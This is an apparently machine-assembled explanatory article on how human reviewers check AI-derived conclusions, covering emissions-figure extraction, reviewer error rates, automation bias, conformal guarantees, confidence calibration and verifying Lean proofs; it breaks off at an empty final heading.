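# How people check conclusions drawn by AI systems

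## What a reviewer is asked to confirm

Many organisations ask a person to check a conclusion drawn by an AI system before anyone acts on it. The conclusion may be a program's rating of a mammogram, or a figure that a language model found in a company's report. An *AI-derived conclusion* is a statement that an AI system infers from documents, data or stated premises, rather than merely copying it from them. The *reviewer* is the person who accepts, rejects or corrects the conclusion.

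### One figure from a company report

Companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions in PDF reports that often run to a hundred pages or more, and researchers, banks and regulators want the numbers in a database. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment based on this task. The researchers showed 2,784 online participants tables from company reports, each with a value to check. One screen showed the statement "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", followed by the question "Is this correct?" and the options "Correct" and "Incorrect". Scope 1 covers direct emissions from a company's operations, Scope 2 covers emissions from purchased electricity, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions along its value chain, such as business travel. The researchers wrote the values themselves instead of using an AI's output, so that they controlled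 which ones were wrong. They modelled the errors on those a language model had made with similar tables.

A *premise* is a statement from which a conclusion is drawn. Here the premises are that the table has a row for Scope 3 emissions and a column for 2020, that the cell where they meet contains the number 533, and that the unit is tonnes of CO2 equivalent (other gases converted into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect). The *inference* is the step from these premises to the claim that 533 is the company's total for that scope and year, which the cells do not state. The *conclusion* is that the company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes. Even this short inference depends on unstated assumptions, such as that the table covers the whole company.

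### Three questions behind one button

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how a layperson can judge an expert's conclusions. He holds that to be justified in believing a conclusion directly from an argument, a hearer must be justified in believing that the premises are true and that they strongly support the conclusion. When the conclusion is a number from a database, someone wanted that number for a purpose, so it must also answer the question that person asked.

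A reviewer can check the premises against the report to see whether the AI system misread 533 as 553, or produced a number that doesn't appear there at all. A reviewer who has only the report can confirm that the company reported 533 tonnes, but not that it emitted that amount. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* that companies mostly calculate their emissions from activity data and conversion factors instead of measuring them.

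A conclusion can lack support even when every premise is true. The Scope 3 row of the same table holds 869 for 2019. If a system gives 869 as the figure for 2020, the number is in the table but the conclusion does not follow. A system can also misread the table and still give the right number. The row for total CO2 emissions also holds 533 for 2020, so a system that read that row by mistake would still be correct. A reviewer who compares the number with the table will rightly accept it, but will have no sign that the same misreading will give a wrong answer in the next report, where the two rows differ.

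A reviewer is also asked to confirm that the conclusion answers the question. The screen in the experiment listed the conditions for a valid value. It had to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount and not a percentage, be in tonnes of CO2 or CO2 equivalent, and follow the scope definitions of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual accounting standard. The heading of the table with the 533 was "Operational CO2 emissions Jelmoli". If the report belongs to a larger group in which Jelmoli is one business, then 533 is the wrong answer to a question about the group, even though the figure is true and was read correctly. Such cases are common. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues applied similar conditions to 139 reports and found no valid emission value in 69 of them, partly because the conditions were strict.

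Reviewers can also misjudge a correct reading. In the experiment, a table from BlackBerry was shown with a correct reading, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. They had to know that companies can report Scope 2 emissions based on either the average emissions of the local power grid or the particular electricity suppliers they have contracts with. Reviewers need a fixed definition to settle such a case, however closely they look at the number. *Scope3Trace* (2026), a system for extracting emissions from reports, took its definitions from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Its guidelines were finished before anyone labelled a document, so that the system's behaviour could not influence what counted as correct.

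A reviewer who clicks "Correct" confirms the premises, support and fit all at once, but a click on "Incorrect" doesn't show which of them failed. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues recovered some of this information by having reviewers choose one of seven listed reasons whenever they marked a value as wrong. Engineers can also use these reasons when they revise the extraction system.

### What each response does to the stored conclusion

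If a reviewer accepts 533, the figure stays and later users will treat it as checked by a person. If the reviewer rejects it, the question about 2020 is open again. If the reviewer corrects it, the new figure is the reviewer's own conclusion, and nobody has checked it unless a second person looks at it. To separate rejection from correction, Beck, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned some participants only to mark a reading as wrong and others to supply the right value as well.

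A reviewer may also decline to decide on a figure. If the database keeps the AI's figure until someone objects, later users can't tell an undecided figure from an accepted one. If the database admits only approved figures, not deciding has the same effect as rejecting. Designers who want a record of what happened need to store "not decided" as a separate status.

A reviewer who escalates a conclusion passes it to someone with more knowledge or authority, and it stays on hold in the meantime. The emissions dataset of Beck, Steinberg and colleagues shows how much work this can involve. The language model GPT-4 extracted the values, and two trained non-experts then checked each report separately. If they disagreed about even one row, or if either of them flagged something as unclear, the whole report went to experts, as happened with 56 of the 139 reports. Two pairs of experts judged each of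 these, agreed completely on 28, and met in person to settle the other 28. They could mark an entry as unresolvable but never did. The remaining 83 reports entered the gold standard, the reference data that others can use to test their systems, on the agreement of the two non-experts alone.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Disregarding an output corresponds roughly to rejection, and overriding it to correction. Reversal can also apply to a conclusion that somebody has already used.

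### Counting right and wrong decisions

A conclusion is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of each outcome for an invented batch of 1,000 conclusions.

| | Conclusion is correct | Conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 855 | 30 (wrong acceptances) |
| Reviewer rejects | 45 (wrong rejections) | 70 |
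| Total | 900 | 100 |

Three rates describe the batch:

- The *incoming error rate*, p, is the share of conclusions that are wrong before review: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The *wrong acceptance rate*, m, is the share of wrong conclusions that the reviewer accepts: 30 of 100, or 30%.
- The *wrong rejection rate*, f, is the share of correct conclusions that the reviewer rejects: 45 of 900, or 5%.

The wrong acceptance rate is the share of wrong conclusions that the reviewer accepts, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted conclusions that are wrong. In this batch the wrong acceptance rate is 30%, but only 30 of the 885 accepted conclusions are wrong, about 3.4%. Beck, Eckman and colleagues call the wrong acceptance rate "undercorrection" (m) and the rate of wrongly rejecting correct conclusions "overcorrection" (f).

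A single accuracy score hides the difference between them. In their experiment, seven readings counted towards each participant's score, four of them wrong and three correct. Someone who pressed "Incorrect" every time without looking would score 57%, with an m of zero and an f of 100%. Someone who pressed "Correct" every time would score 43%, with an m of 100% and an f of zero. If only 10% of the readings were wrong, as in the invented batch, the second person would score 90%, still without looking.

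Reviews do not always fit into the table's four cells. A correction counts as a rejection here, because the reviewer did not accept what the AI said. Abstentions and escalations stay outside the table until someone decides, and their number should be reported along with m and f. Some answers are neither plainly right nor wrong. In *ESG-Bench* (2026), a dataset of AI answers to questions about company reports, two reviewers judged every answer and could label it "incomplete", meaning partly accurate but missing key information. To compute an error rate from such labels, someone has to decide whether incomplete answers count as right or wrong, and that choice can change p considerably.

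Reviewers also can't see the columns in their daily work. A reviewer's log shows which conclusions were accepted and rejected, but identifying the mistaken decisions requires a gold standard or some other source of the truth.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which people do not check easily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A reviewer shows the weak form by approving the AI's figure of 869 for 2020 without opening the table, and the strong form by seeing 533 in the table but still approving 869 because they suppose the AI must know better.

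Under this definition, accepting a wrong conclusion is automation bias only if the available evidence contradicts it. If the company misreported its emissions and nothing in the report reveals that, a reviewer who accepts the wrong figure has not shown automation bias. Some definitions are looser. Article 14, for example, refers to a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, and does not mention contrary evidence. Automation bias can also produce errors that m does not include. Researchers call it an omission error when a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. GPT-4 sometimes missed emission values that were in a report, and a reviewer who looks only at the extracted values will not notice, because the missing values have no rows to reject.

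The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, undue distrust of a machine's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants forecast outcomes such as the later success of business school students, then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The model was more accurate in all five studies. People who had seen its results, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. A reviewer who rejects a bad system's output is not showing algorithm aversion, because the distrust is justified.

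Automation bias raises m and algorithm aversion raises f, but a high rate does not prove either tendency. For example, most participants rejected the correct BlackBerry figure, and the most likely reason is that they did not know the accounting rule.

### What an acceptance is worth as evidence

A valid proof leaves no case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. A reviewer's acceptance leaves many: 30 of them in the invented batch. What it can do is make the conclusion more probable, and Goldman worked out when the agreement of a second person does so. The argument concerns human experts but carries over if the AI system takes the place of the first expert and the reviewer that of the second. The agreement counts by the ratio of two probabilities: the probability that the reviewer accepts the conclusion if it is true, divided by the probability that the reviewer accepts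 it if it is false. In the terms of the table this is

(1 − f) / m

For the invented batch, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. Before review, the odds that a conclusion is correct are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. Acceptance multiplies those odds by the ratio, giving 28.5 to 1, which matches the 855 correct and 30 wrong conclusions in the top row. That is a useful gain for perhaps a minute's work when the conclusion is a figure read out of a PDF and no proof is available.

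The gain disappears when the ratio is 1, as it is for a reviewer who accepts everything or one who rejects a fifth of conclusions at random. The second reviewer accepts 80% of the true conclusions and 80% of the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This reviewer would look diligent, with 200 rejections logged in 1,000, but one in ten of the accepted conclusions would be wrong, the same proportion as before review. In general, an acceptance adds nothing when m and f sum to 100%, and it counts against the conclusion when they sum to more.

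The ratio can differ between kinds of error. A careful reader who knows nothing about emissions accounting will rarely pass a misread digit, so their acceptance is good evidence that the digits are right. But it may be almost no evidence that the figure covers the right part of the company or uses the right version of Scope 2.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can depend on the truth. The second person may form it independently, as when a reviewer finds the figure in the report without having seen the AI's answer. Or the person may start from the first opinion and look for reasons it could be false, such as a figure taken from the wrong year, given in the wrong unit, or drawn from a table that covers only one subsidiary. Either way, the reviewer has some chance of catching an error the AI system made.

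A second reviewer also helps only if they would catch some of the errors the first one missed. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The two non-experts who checked each emissions report worked separately, but both could see GPT-4's figure. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues say it is unclear how far their reviewers tended to confirm what the model had extracted. If both accepted the same wrong figure, it entered the gold standard without an expert seeing it.

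## Sorting conclusions by what supports them

How much a reviewer has to check depends on how the AI system reached its conclusion. Suppose an emissions database holds three figures for one company. A program calculated the first, a total, by adding the stored Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures. A statistical model estimated the second, a missing Scope 3 figure, from the company's size and industry, and gave a range. A language model extracted the third from a PDF. All three look alike in the database but can be wrong in different ways, so the reviewer first needs to know how each was produced.

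### Conclusions that follow by rule

Under the classical definition, an argument is deductively *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic and Probability*, 2013). It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument with a false premise can therefore have a false conclusion.

A rule-based reasoner is a program that stores facts and applies fixed rules to them. Suppose one stores two facts about an invented company: "The Leeds plant is part of the Northern division" and "The Northern division is part of Aldor Group". It also has the rule that if x is part of y, and y is part of z, then x is part of z. The two facts fit this rule, with the Northern division as y, so the program adds the fact "The Leeds plant is part of Aldor Group". If it also records which facts and rule it used, a reviewer can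 retrace the step.

The rule itself must never lead from true facts to a false one. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives two similar examples. If Mary gets a higher mark than John, and John gets a higher mark than Sue, then Mary's mark must be higher than Sue's. But if Mary beats John at tennis and John beats Sue, Sue may still beat Mary. A reasoner whose rule treated "beats" like "gets a higher mark than" would store false results with no sign of error.

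A rule system is sound if its rules can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from stated rules, definitions and axioms. When a sound rule system or a proof checker has verified every step, the result is a *formally guaranteed conclusion*, which must be true if its premises are. This verification does not establish that the formal statement means the same as the ordinary sentence it stands for.

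### Conclusions that their grounds make likely

Inductive inference goes from observed cases to other cases. The encyclopedia's example is a person who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Abductive inference goes from an observation to the explanation that seems to fit it best. If a company's reported emissions halve in a year, a system might conclude that the company sold a factory, although it may only have changed its accounting method.

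These are *heuristic conclusions*, which their grounds support but do not make certain. New information can undermine them. One black swan refutes the generalisation, and a footnote about accounting methods weakens the story about the factory. A valid argument, by contrast, stays valid when premises are added. A reviewer of a heuristic conclusion therefore has to check what the system did not look at, as well as whether it read its sources correctly.

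A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned in training. The resulting argument may be valid, but nothing in this process ensures that each step follows from the ones before. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) write in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, language models "do not come with correctness guarantees". The conclusion is therefore heuristic, even if the model presents it as a proof. If a proof checker accepts a formal version of the proof, the conclusion is formally guaranteed, however the model found it.

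### Guarantees over many cases

A *statistical guarantee* is a proven limit on how often a method errs over many cases. Conformal prediction is a general way of obtaining one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version, which would work like this for the model that estimates missing emissions:

1. Engineers set aside 99 companies whose true emissions they know and which the model did not see in training.
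2. They measure how far the model's estimate is from the truth for each company.
3. They sort the 99 errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 40 tonnes.
4. For every new company, they report the model's estimate plus or minus 40 tonnes.

The range will contain the true figure with a probability of at least 90%. To see why, add the new company's unknown error to the 99 known ones. If the new company is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 companies is equally likely, then its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the range contains the truth. In general, with n companies set aside and an allowed error rate α, the engineers take the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and

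P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

The argument does not require a good model. A poor one makes large errors on the 99 companies, and so its ranges are wide.

This probability is an average over all the companies that might come along. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If no more than 5% of patients are under 25, the predictions could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall. A database could be wrong about all its smallest companies in the same way and still meet its target.

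A guarantee for each individual case would remove the problem, but Barber and colleagues recount a proof that no useful method can give one without assumptions about the data. The data might behave differently at exactly the new patient's combination of age, history and symptoms, and a finite sample cannot rule that out. To cover this possibility, a method would need ranges of infinite average length. They also show that settling for a weaker guarantee helps little. To guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, a method can do essentially no better than give everyone a 99.5% range. But if engineers name a few groups in advance, such as small and large companies, a modified method can guarantee coverage in each.

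Long-run coverage also depends on which companies the engineers set aside. According to a formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the coverage from one set of 99 independently drawn companies typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With 999 companies, the difference is about one point.

Researchers have extended the method to written answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a program splits a language model's answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. This version guarantees that all the remaining claims are correct with a probability of at least 1 − α. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for image descriptions, instead limits the expected share of wrong claims among those it keeps to α. If α is 10% and every answer keeps ten claims, *IntroConformal*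 would allow one wrong claim in every answer, whereas the first guarantee would allow errors in no more than about one answer in ten.

Both guarantees depend on the test cases resembling the cases in use. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from another model, the share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Strict targets also left some answers with no claims, and an empty answer counts as correct.

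### Why a confidence score is not a guarantee

Many systems attach a confidence score to each conclusion. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the conclusions scored at 70% are correct. Suppose a system gives 70% to every figure it reads. Half the figures come from clean tables, where it is right 90% of the time, and half from blurred scans, where it is right 50% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but 70% is too low for the figures from clean tables and too high for those from blurred scans. *Beyond calibration* (2022) makes this point about classifiers in general.

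Conformal prediction also works only on average, but its error rate has a proven limit under a stated condition, whereas good calibration has usually been shown only for the cases someone happened to test.

The confidence that language models state can be far from calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A person who guesses at random and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than the random guesser.

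The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so that comparison is weaker evidence of bad calibration than it seems. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does point to bad calibration.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is too high on average, especially on hard tasks, and too low on the easiest ones. It is therefore most inflated on hard tasks, where a reviewer most needs a warning. A reviewer should also check whether a score is the model's stated confidence or comes from the probabilities it assigns to its words. Either can be well calibrated when the other is not, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*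 (2026).

### Doubt about the premises

A formal guarantee removes doubt about the steps of an argument but passes on doubt about its premises. Let the uncertainty u of a statement be the probability that it is false. If a conclusion C follows validly from premises A₁ to Aₙ, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

Patrick Suppes first proved this in 1966, and the philosopher Ernest Adams built a theory of uncertain reasoning on it. Edgington explains it with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, whose lengths of 0.9 and 0.8 stand for the probabilities of two premises. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. So the probability that both premises are true is at least 70%, and a conclusion that follows from them is at least as probable. Its uncertainty is at most 30%, the sum of the premises' uncertainties of 10% and 20%. The same method works for more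 premises, added one at a time.

If each of the two stored facts about the Leeds plant is 99% certain, the derived fact is at least 98% certain. With ten premises that are each 99% certain, the conclusion can be up to 10% uncertain. It reaches that limit if it is false whenever any premise is false and no two premises are ever false together. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one premise is false is 9.6%. If all ten premises come from one source and are either all true or all false, that chance is 1%. A valid proof from the same ten premises has the same 10% limit even if it has a thousand steps.

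Some conclusions do not need all their premises. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) describes a hypothetical telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. It follows from the 1,000 answers that exactly 629 are Democrats. But if each answer is 1% uncertain, the uncertainties add up to far more than 100%, and the rule guarantees nothing. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. A refined version of the rule counts only a thirtieth of the uncertainty of each of those 629 answers, which limits the conclusion's uncertainty to about 21%.

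If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a billion. Adams and Levine point out that independence is itself an inductive assumption. Most of the confidence in this deduced conclusion therefore comes from a belief about how survey errors arise, which a reviewer can question. For example, the errors would not be independent if one interviewer had filled in 30 answers without making the calls.

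### Errors along a chain of heuristic steps

Each step in a chain of heuristic steps can introduce an error. If each step is correct with probability r and errors are independent, the chance that all t steps are correct is rᵗ. For 20 steps that are each 98% reliable, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance rises to about 82%. Even if errors are not independent, a chain of 20 steps that are each 98% reliable is correct at least 60% of the time, because the chance of any error is at most 20 × 2%, or 40%.

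These figures are for chains with no error anywhere. The final answer can be right more often, because a later step may correct a mistake or not depend on it.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models fit the formula. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

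*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that error rates can also fall partway through a chain. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and anyone who wants to know how reliable a system is over 20 steps has to test it on 20-step chains.

### Does accepting each conclusion mean accepting them all?

In the invented batch of 1,000 conclusions, the reviewer accepted 885, of which 30 were wrong. Each accepted conclusion had about a 97% chance of being right, so it seems reasonable to believe each of them. It also seems reasonable to believe that some of them are wrong, but these beliefs cannot all be true.

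Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described the same situation for an author who believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. He tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the collection is not. He conceded the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some beliefs to make the collection rational, with no way of telling which ones.

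The philosopher Henry Kyburg had already rejected the assumption behind the puzzle, that anyone who rationally believes two statements must also rationally believe them together. He gave the example of a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket is 99% certain to lose, but it would be absurd to conclude that they all will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* raises the objection that people normally revise their views when they discover a contradiction, and it is unclear why they should if inconsistent beliefs are acceptable. Kyburg might reply that inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread over hundreds of statements but not over four or five.

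Edgington avoids the puzzle by replacing plain belief with degrees of belief. Two conclusions that are each 99% certain are together at least 98% certain, so joining them loses little certainty, but joining a hundred may leave none. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, similarly keeps the rule for joining conclusions but treats it as "lossy".

Degrees of belief work less well for pure logic. The encyclopedia describes a student who picks 100 statements as true from a list of logical truths and contradictions, but believes that at least one pick is wrong. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so if all the picks are correct, it gives a probability of 0 to any of them being wrong, even though the student's doubt is sensible. A person who checks long proofs by hand is in a similar position.

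For figures in a database, where error rates can be measured, Edgington's answer is the most useful. A reviewer who accepts each of the 885 conclusions is committed to each one probably being right, but not to all of them being right. Someone who looks up one company can rely on that, but a claim that none of the 885 companies emitted more than a certain amount needs separate evidence, because one wrong figure could make it false. A claim that most of them stayed below that amount can still be true despite a few errors, like the claim that at least 600 people in the survey are Democrats.

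The table shows what remains for a person to check under each kind of support.

| Support | What it provides | What remains for a person to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction verified by a sound rule system or proof checker | The conclusion is true if the premises are | Whether the premises are true, whether the formal statement means what the ordinary one does, and whether it answers the question |
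| Statistical guarantee | A proven limit on errors over many cases | Whether the test cases resemble the current ones, whether the method fails a particular group, and the individual case itself |
| Calibrated confidence score | An average success rate in past tests | Which signal the score comes from, whether this case is harder than others with the same score, and the individual case itself |
| Induction | Support from observed cases | Whether the cases are representative, and whether there are counterexamples |
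| Abduction | An explanation that fits the observations | Whether another explanation fits as well or better |
| Language model's reasoning without a formal check | An answer, sometimes with written reasons | The premises, every step the conclusion depends on, missing information, and whether it answers the question |

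## Checking a formally guaranteed conclusion

When a proof checker has verified every step of an argument, nobody needs to follow the steps again, but a person still has to find out what was proved and from which assumptions. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof hundreds of pages long. A reader who trusts the checker only has to determine whether the formal statement is *faithful*, that is, whether it means the same as the theorem they have in mind.

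Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks the proofs. It accepts a few statements, called axioms, without proof. Most Lean projects build on mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that took nine years to write.

### Reading the formal statement

Take the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". On the real line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends. A function attains its maximum if some point of the set gives a value at least as large as every other point does. A faithful Lean version for the real line looks like this:

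```
theorem attains_max (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h₁ : IsCompact K) (h₂ : K.Nonempty)
    (h₃ : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first three lines introduce a set K of real numbers and a function f, with the assumptions that K is compact and has at least one element and that f is continuous on K. The last line is the conclusion that there is (∃) a point x in K such that, for every (∀) point y in K, f(y) is at most f(x).

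*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares this version with two unfaithful ones that Lean also accepts as well-formed statements. One omits the assumption that K is nonempty. That makes the statement false, because the empty set is compact but a function on it has no maximum, since there is no point x to choose. This false version is closer to the wording of the English sentence than the faithful one is, because mathematicians usually leave "nonempty" unsaid.

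The other unfaithful version swaps the two halves of the conclusion:

```
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Because x may now depend on y, one can always choose x = y, so the statement is true of every function on every set. It holds even for f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1, where f has no maximum.

Trying to prove the statement exposes the missing assumption, because the proof fails, but it doesn't expose the swap, because the swapped version has a one-line proof. A reader can catch both mistakes by trying small cases. The version without "nonempty" is false for the empty set. The swapped version stays true without compactness, while the real theorem fails, so they are different statements.

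A Lean file can also declare assumptions before the theorem, outside its statement. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, mentions contradictory declarations before a theorem as a simple way to make a proof look believable, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

### Tracing the definitions

A statement can look right even when one of its terms has an unexpected meaning, so the reader has to look up terms such as `IsCompact` and `ContinuousOn`. If a definition is in mathlib, many people have already used it, and someone would probably have noticed a mistake. A definition that the proof's author wrote just for this proof hasn't been tested in that way.

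Familiar definitions can mislead too. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI system translate a textbook exercise into a formal statement. The exercise is to prove that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. When a matrix has no inverse, mathlib uses the zero matrix instead. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the translated exercise but does not contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. Three people scored the translation's faithfulness from 0 to 10, and gave it 10, 5 and 2.

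Another translation used mathlib's term `HasSum` for a series that converges. In a textbook, a series usually converges if its running totals approach a limit. `HasSum` also requires the terms to give the same total in any order. The running totals of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approach about 0.69, but reordering the terms can change the total, so the series has no sum in mathlib's sense. The formal theorem therefore covered fewer series than the textbook's theorem. Two of three human reviewers passed it, and so did two language models, before a check in Lean revealed the mismatch.

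Sometimes the reader also has to trace the definitions in the original text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem from a linear algebra textbook whose theorems allow both real and complex numbers. The book explains this long before the theorem and does not repeat it there. An expert-curated collection of formal statements contained a version for complex numbers only, which other experts later corrected. Similarly, the version of the theorem about maxima given above is too narrow if the theorem comes from a topology textbook, where compact sets need not consist of real numbers.

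In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow pointed out that this comparison is much harder for a lemma in a new paper than for a famous conjecture. Many people have examined the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but an average referee working alone has to compare the lemma with its Lean version.

### Listing the axioms and recompiling

The remaining checks are mostly mechanical. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* arranges them from the quickest to the strictest.

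| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Double blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor | Gaps and errors in this theorem's own proof |
| The list of axioms, from the command `#print axioms` | Gaps in earlier results that the proof uses, and axioms that somebody added |
| Replaying the stored proofs with the program `lean4checker` | Some bugs in how Lean handles proofs, and code that adds a theorem without sending it through the kernel |
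| Recompiling with the program `comparator` | Code that changes what the theorem means or tampers with the computer that checks it |

Lean lets an author write `sorry` where a proof is missing. The check marks appear even if an earlier lemma contains a `sorry`, but the axiom list then includes `sorryAx`. A clean list has no entries other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard axioms of Lean's logic. The entry `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relied on running compiled code, so its correctness also depends on Lean's compiler.

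This check would have caught a real failure. A participant in Rute's discussion recalls that some proofs published with the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid because a bug in an old version of Lean had filled gaps with `sorry` without warning.

The axiom list does not show assumptions stated in the theorem itself. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes an example in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean version of the disproof, but its theorem was that the conjecture is false *if* a deep result in number theory is true. The proof of that result takes more than 100 pages. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI published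 a version without the assumption. An AI model had written its 1.2 million lines in three weeks.

A proof with a clean axiom list can also establish a weaker theorem than the reader expects. A package on Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, contains another disproof of Erdős's conjecture that uses only the three standard axioms. According to the package's description, OpenAI proved more. OpenAI's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the package doesn't prove a bound of this kind.

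To use `comparator`, a trusted person writes the theorem without a proof in a separate *challenge file*. The program then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code can do no damage. Outside the sandbox, it runs the finished proof through the kernel again and checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file. This protects against a file that redefines a familiar symbol such as ≤.

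The reference manual counts both unreviewed AI-generated proofs and deliberate attempts to deceive as potentially malicious, but it recommends `comparator` only for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. That seems too narrow, since writing the formal statement independently is about the best way for a reviewer to check that it is faithful. But if the challenge file itself has the swapped ∀ and ∃, a proof of the trivial statement will pass every check in the table.

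### A 1,076-line proof in under five minutes

On 11 July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page PDF in which OpenAI's model Sol answered a 60-year-old question from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same rule holds for group schemes, which are more general, and Sol had found one of order 4 for which it fails.

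Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI, and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line version from Anthropic's model Fable. He first scanned it for commands that might delete his files, since Lean code can do that. Then he compiled it and confirmed that the theorem used only concepts from mathlib, that it stated that a counterexample exists, and that Lean accepted the proof. This took him less than five minutes, and he did not have to follow Sol's argument.

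The check was quick because the question was well known and mathlib already had every definition it needed. Buzzard also knew who had sent the file. With a file from a stranger, it would be wise to also check the axiom list and run `comparator`.

A much larger result followed in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean. The official description of the problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. A reader therefore has to check which statement the Lean theorem corresponds to, and whether the conditions on the fluid's starting state and on outside forces match.

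Suppose an impossibility theorem in Lean states that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a certain quantity. The reader has to check that the formal definition of a computation is broad enough, because the theorem does not rule out any computation that the definition omits. For a counterexample like Sol's, the reader has to check instead that the definition is not so broad that it admits an object mathematicians would not count.

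### How often the formal statement means something else

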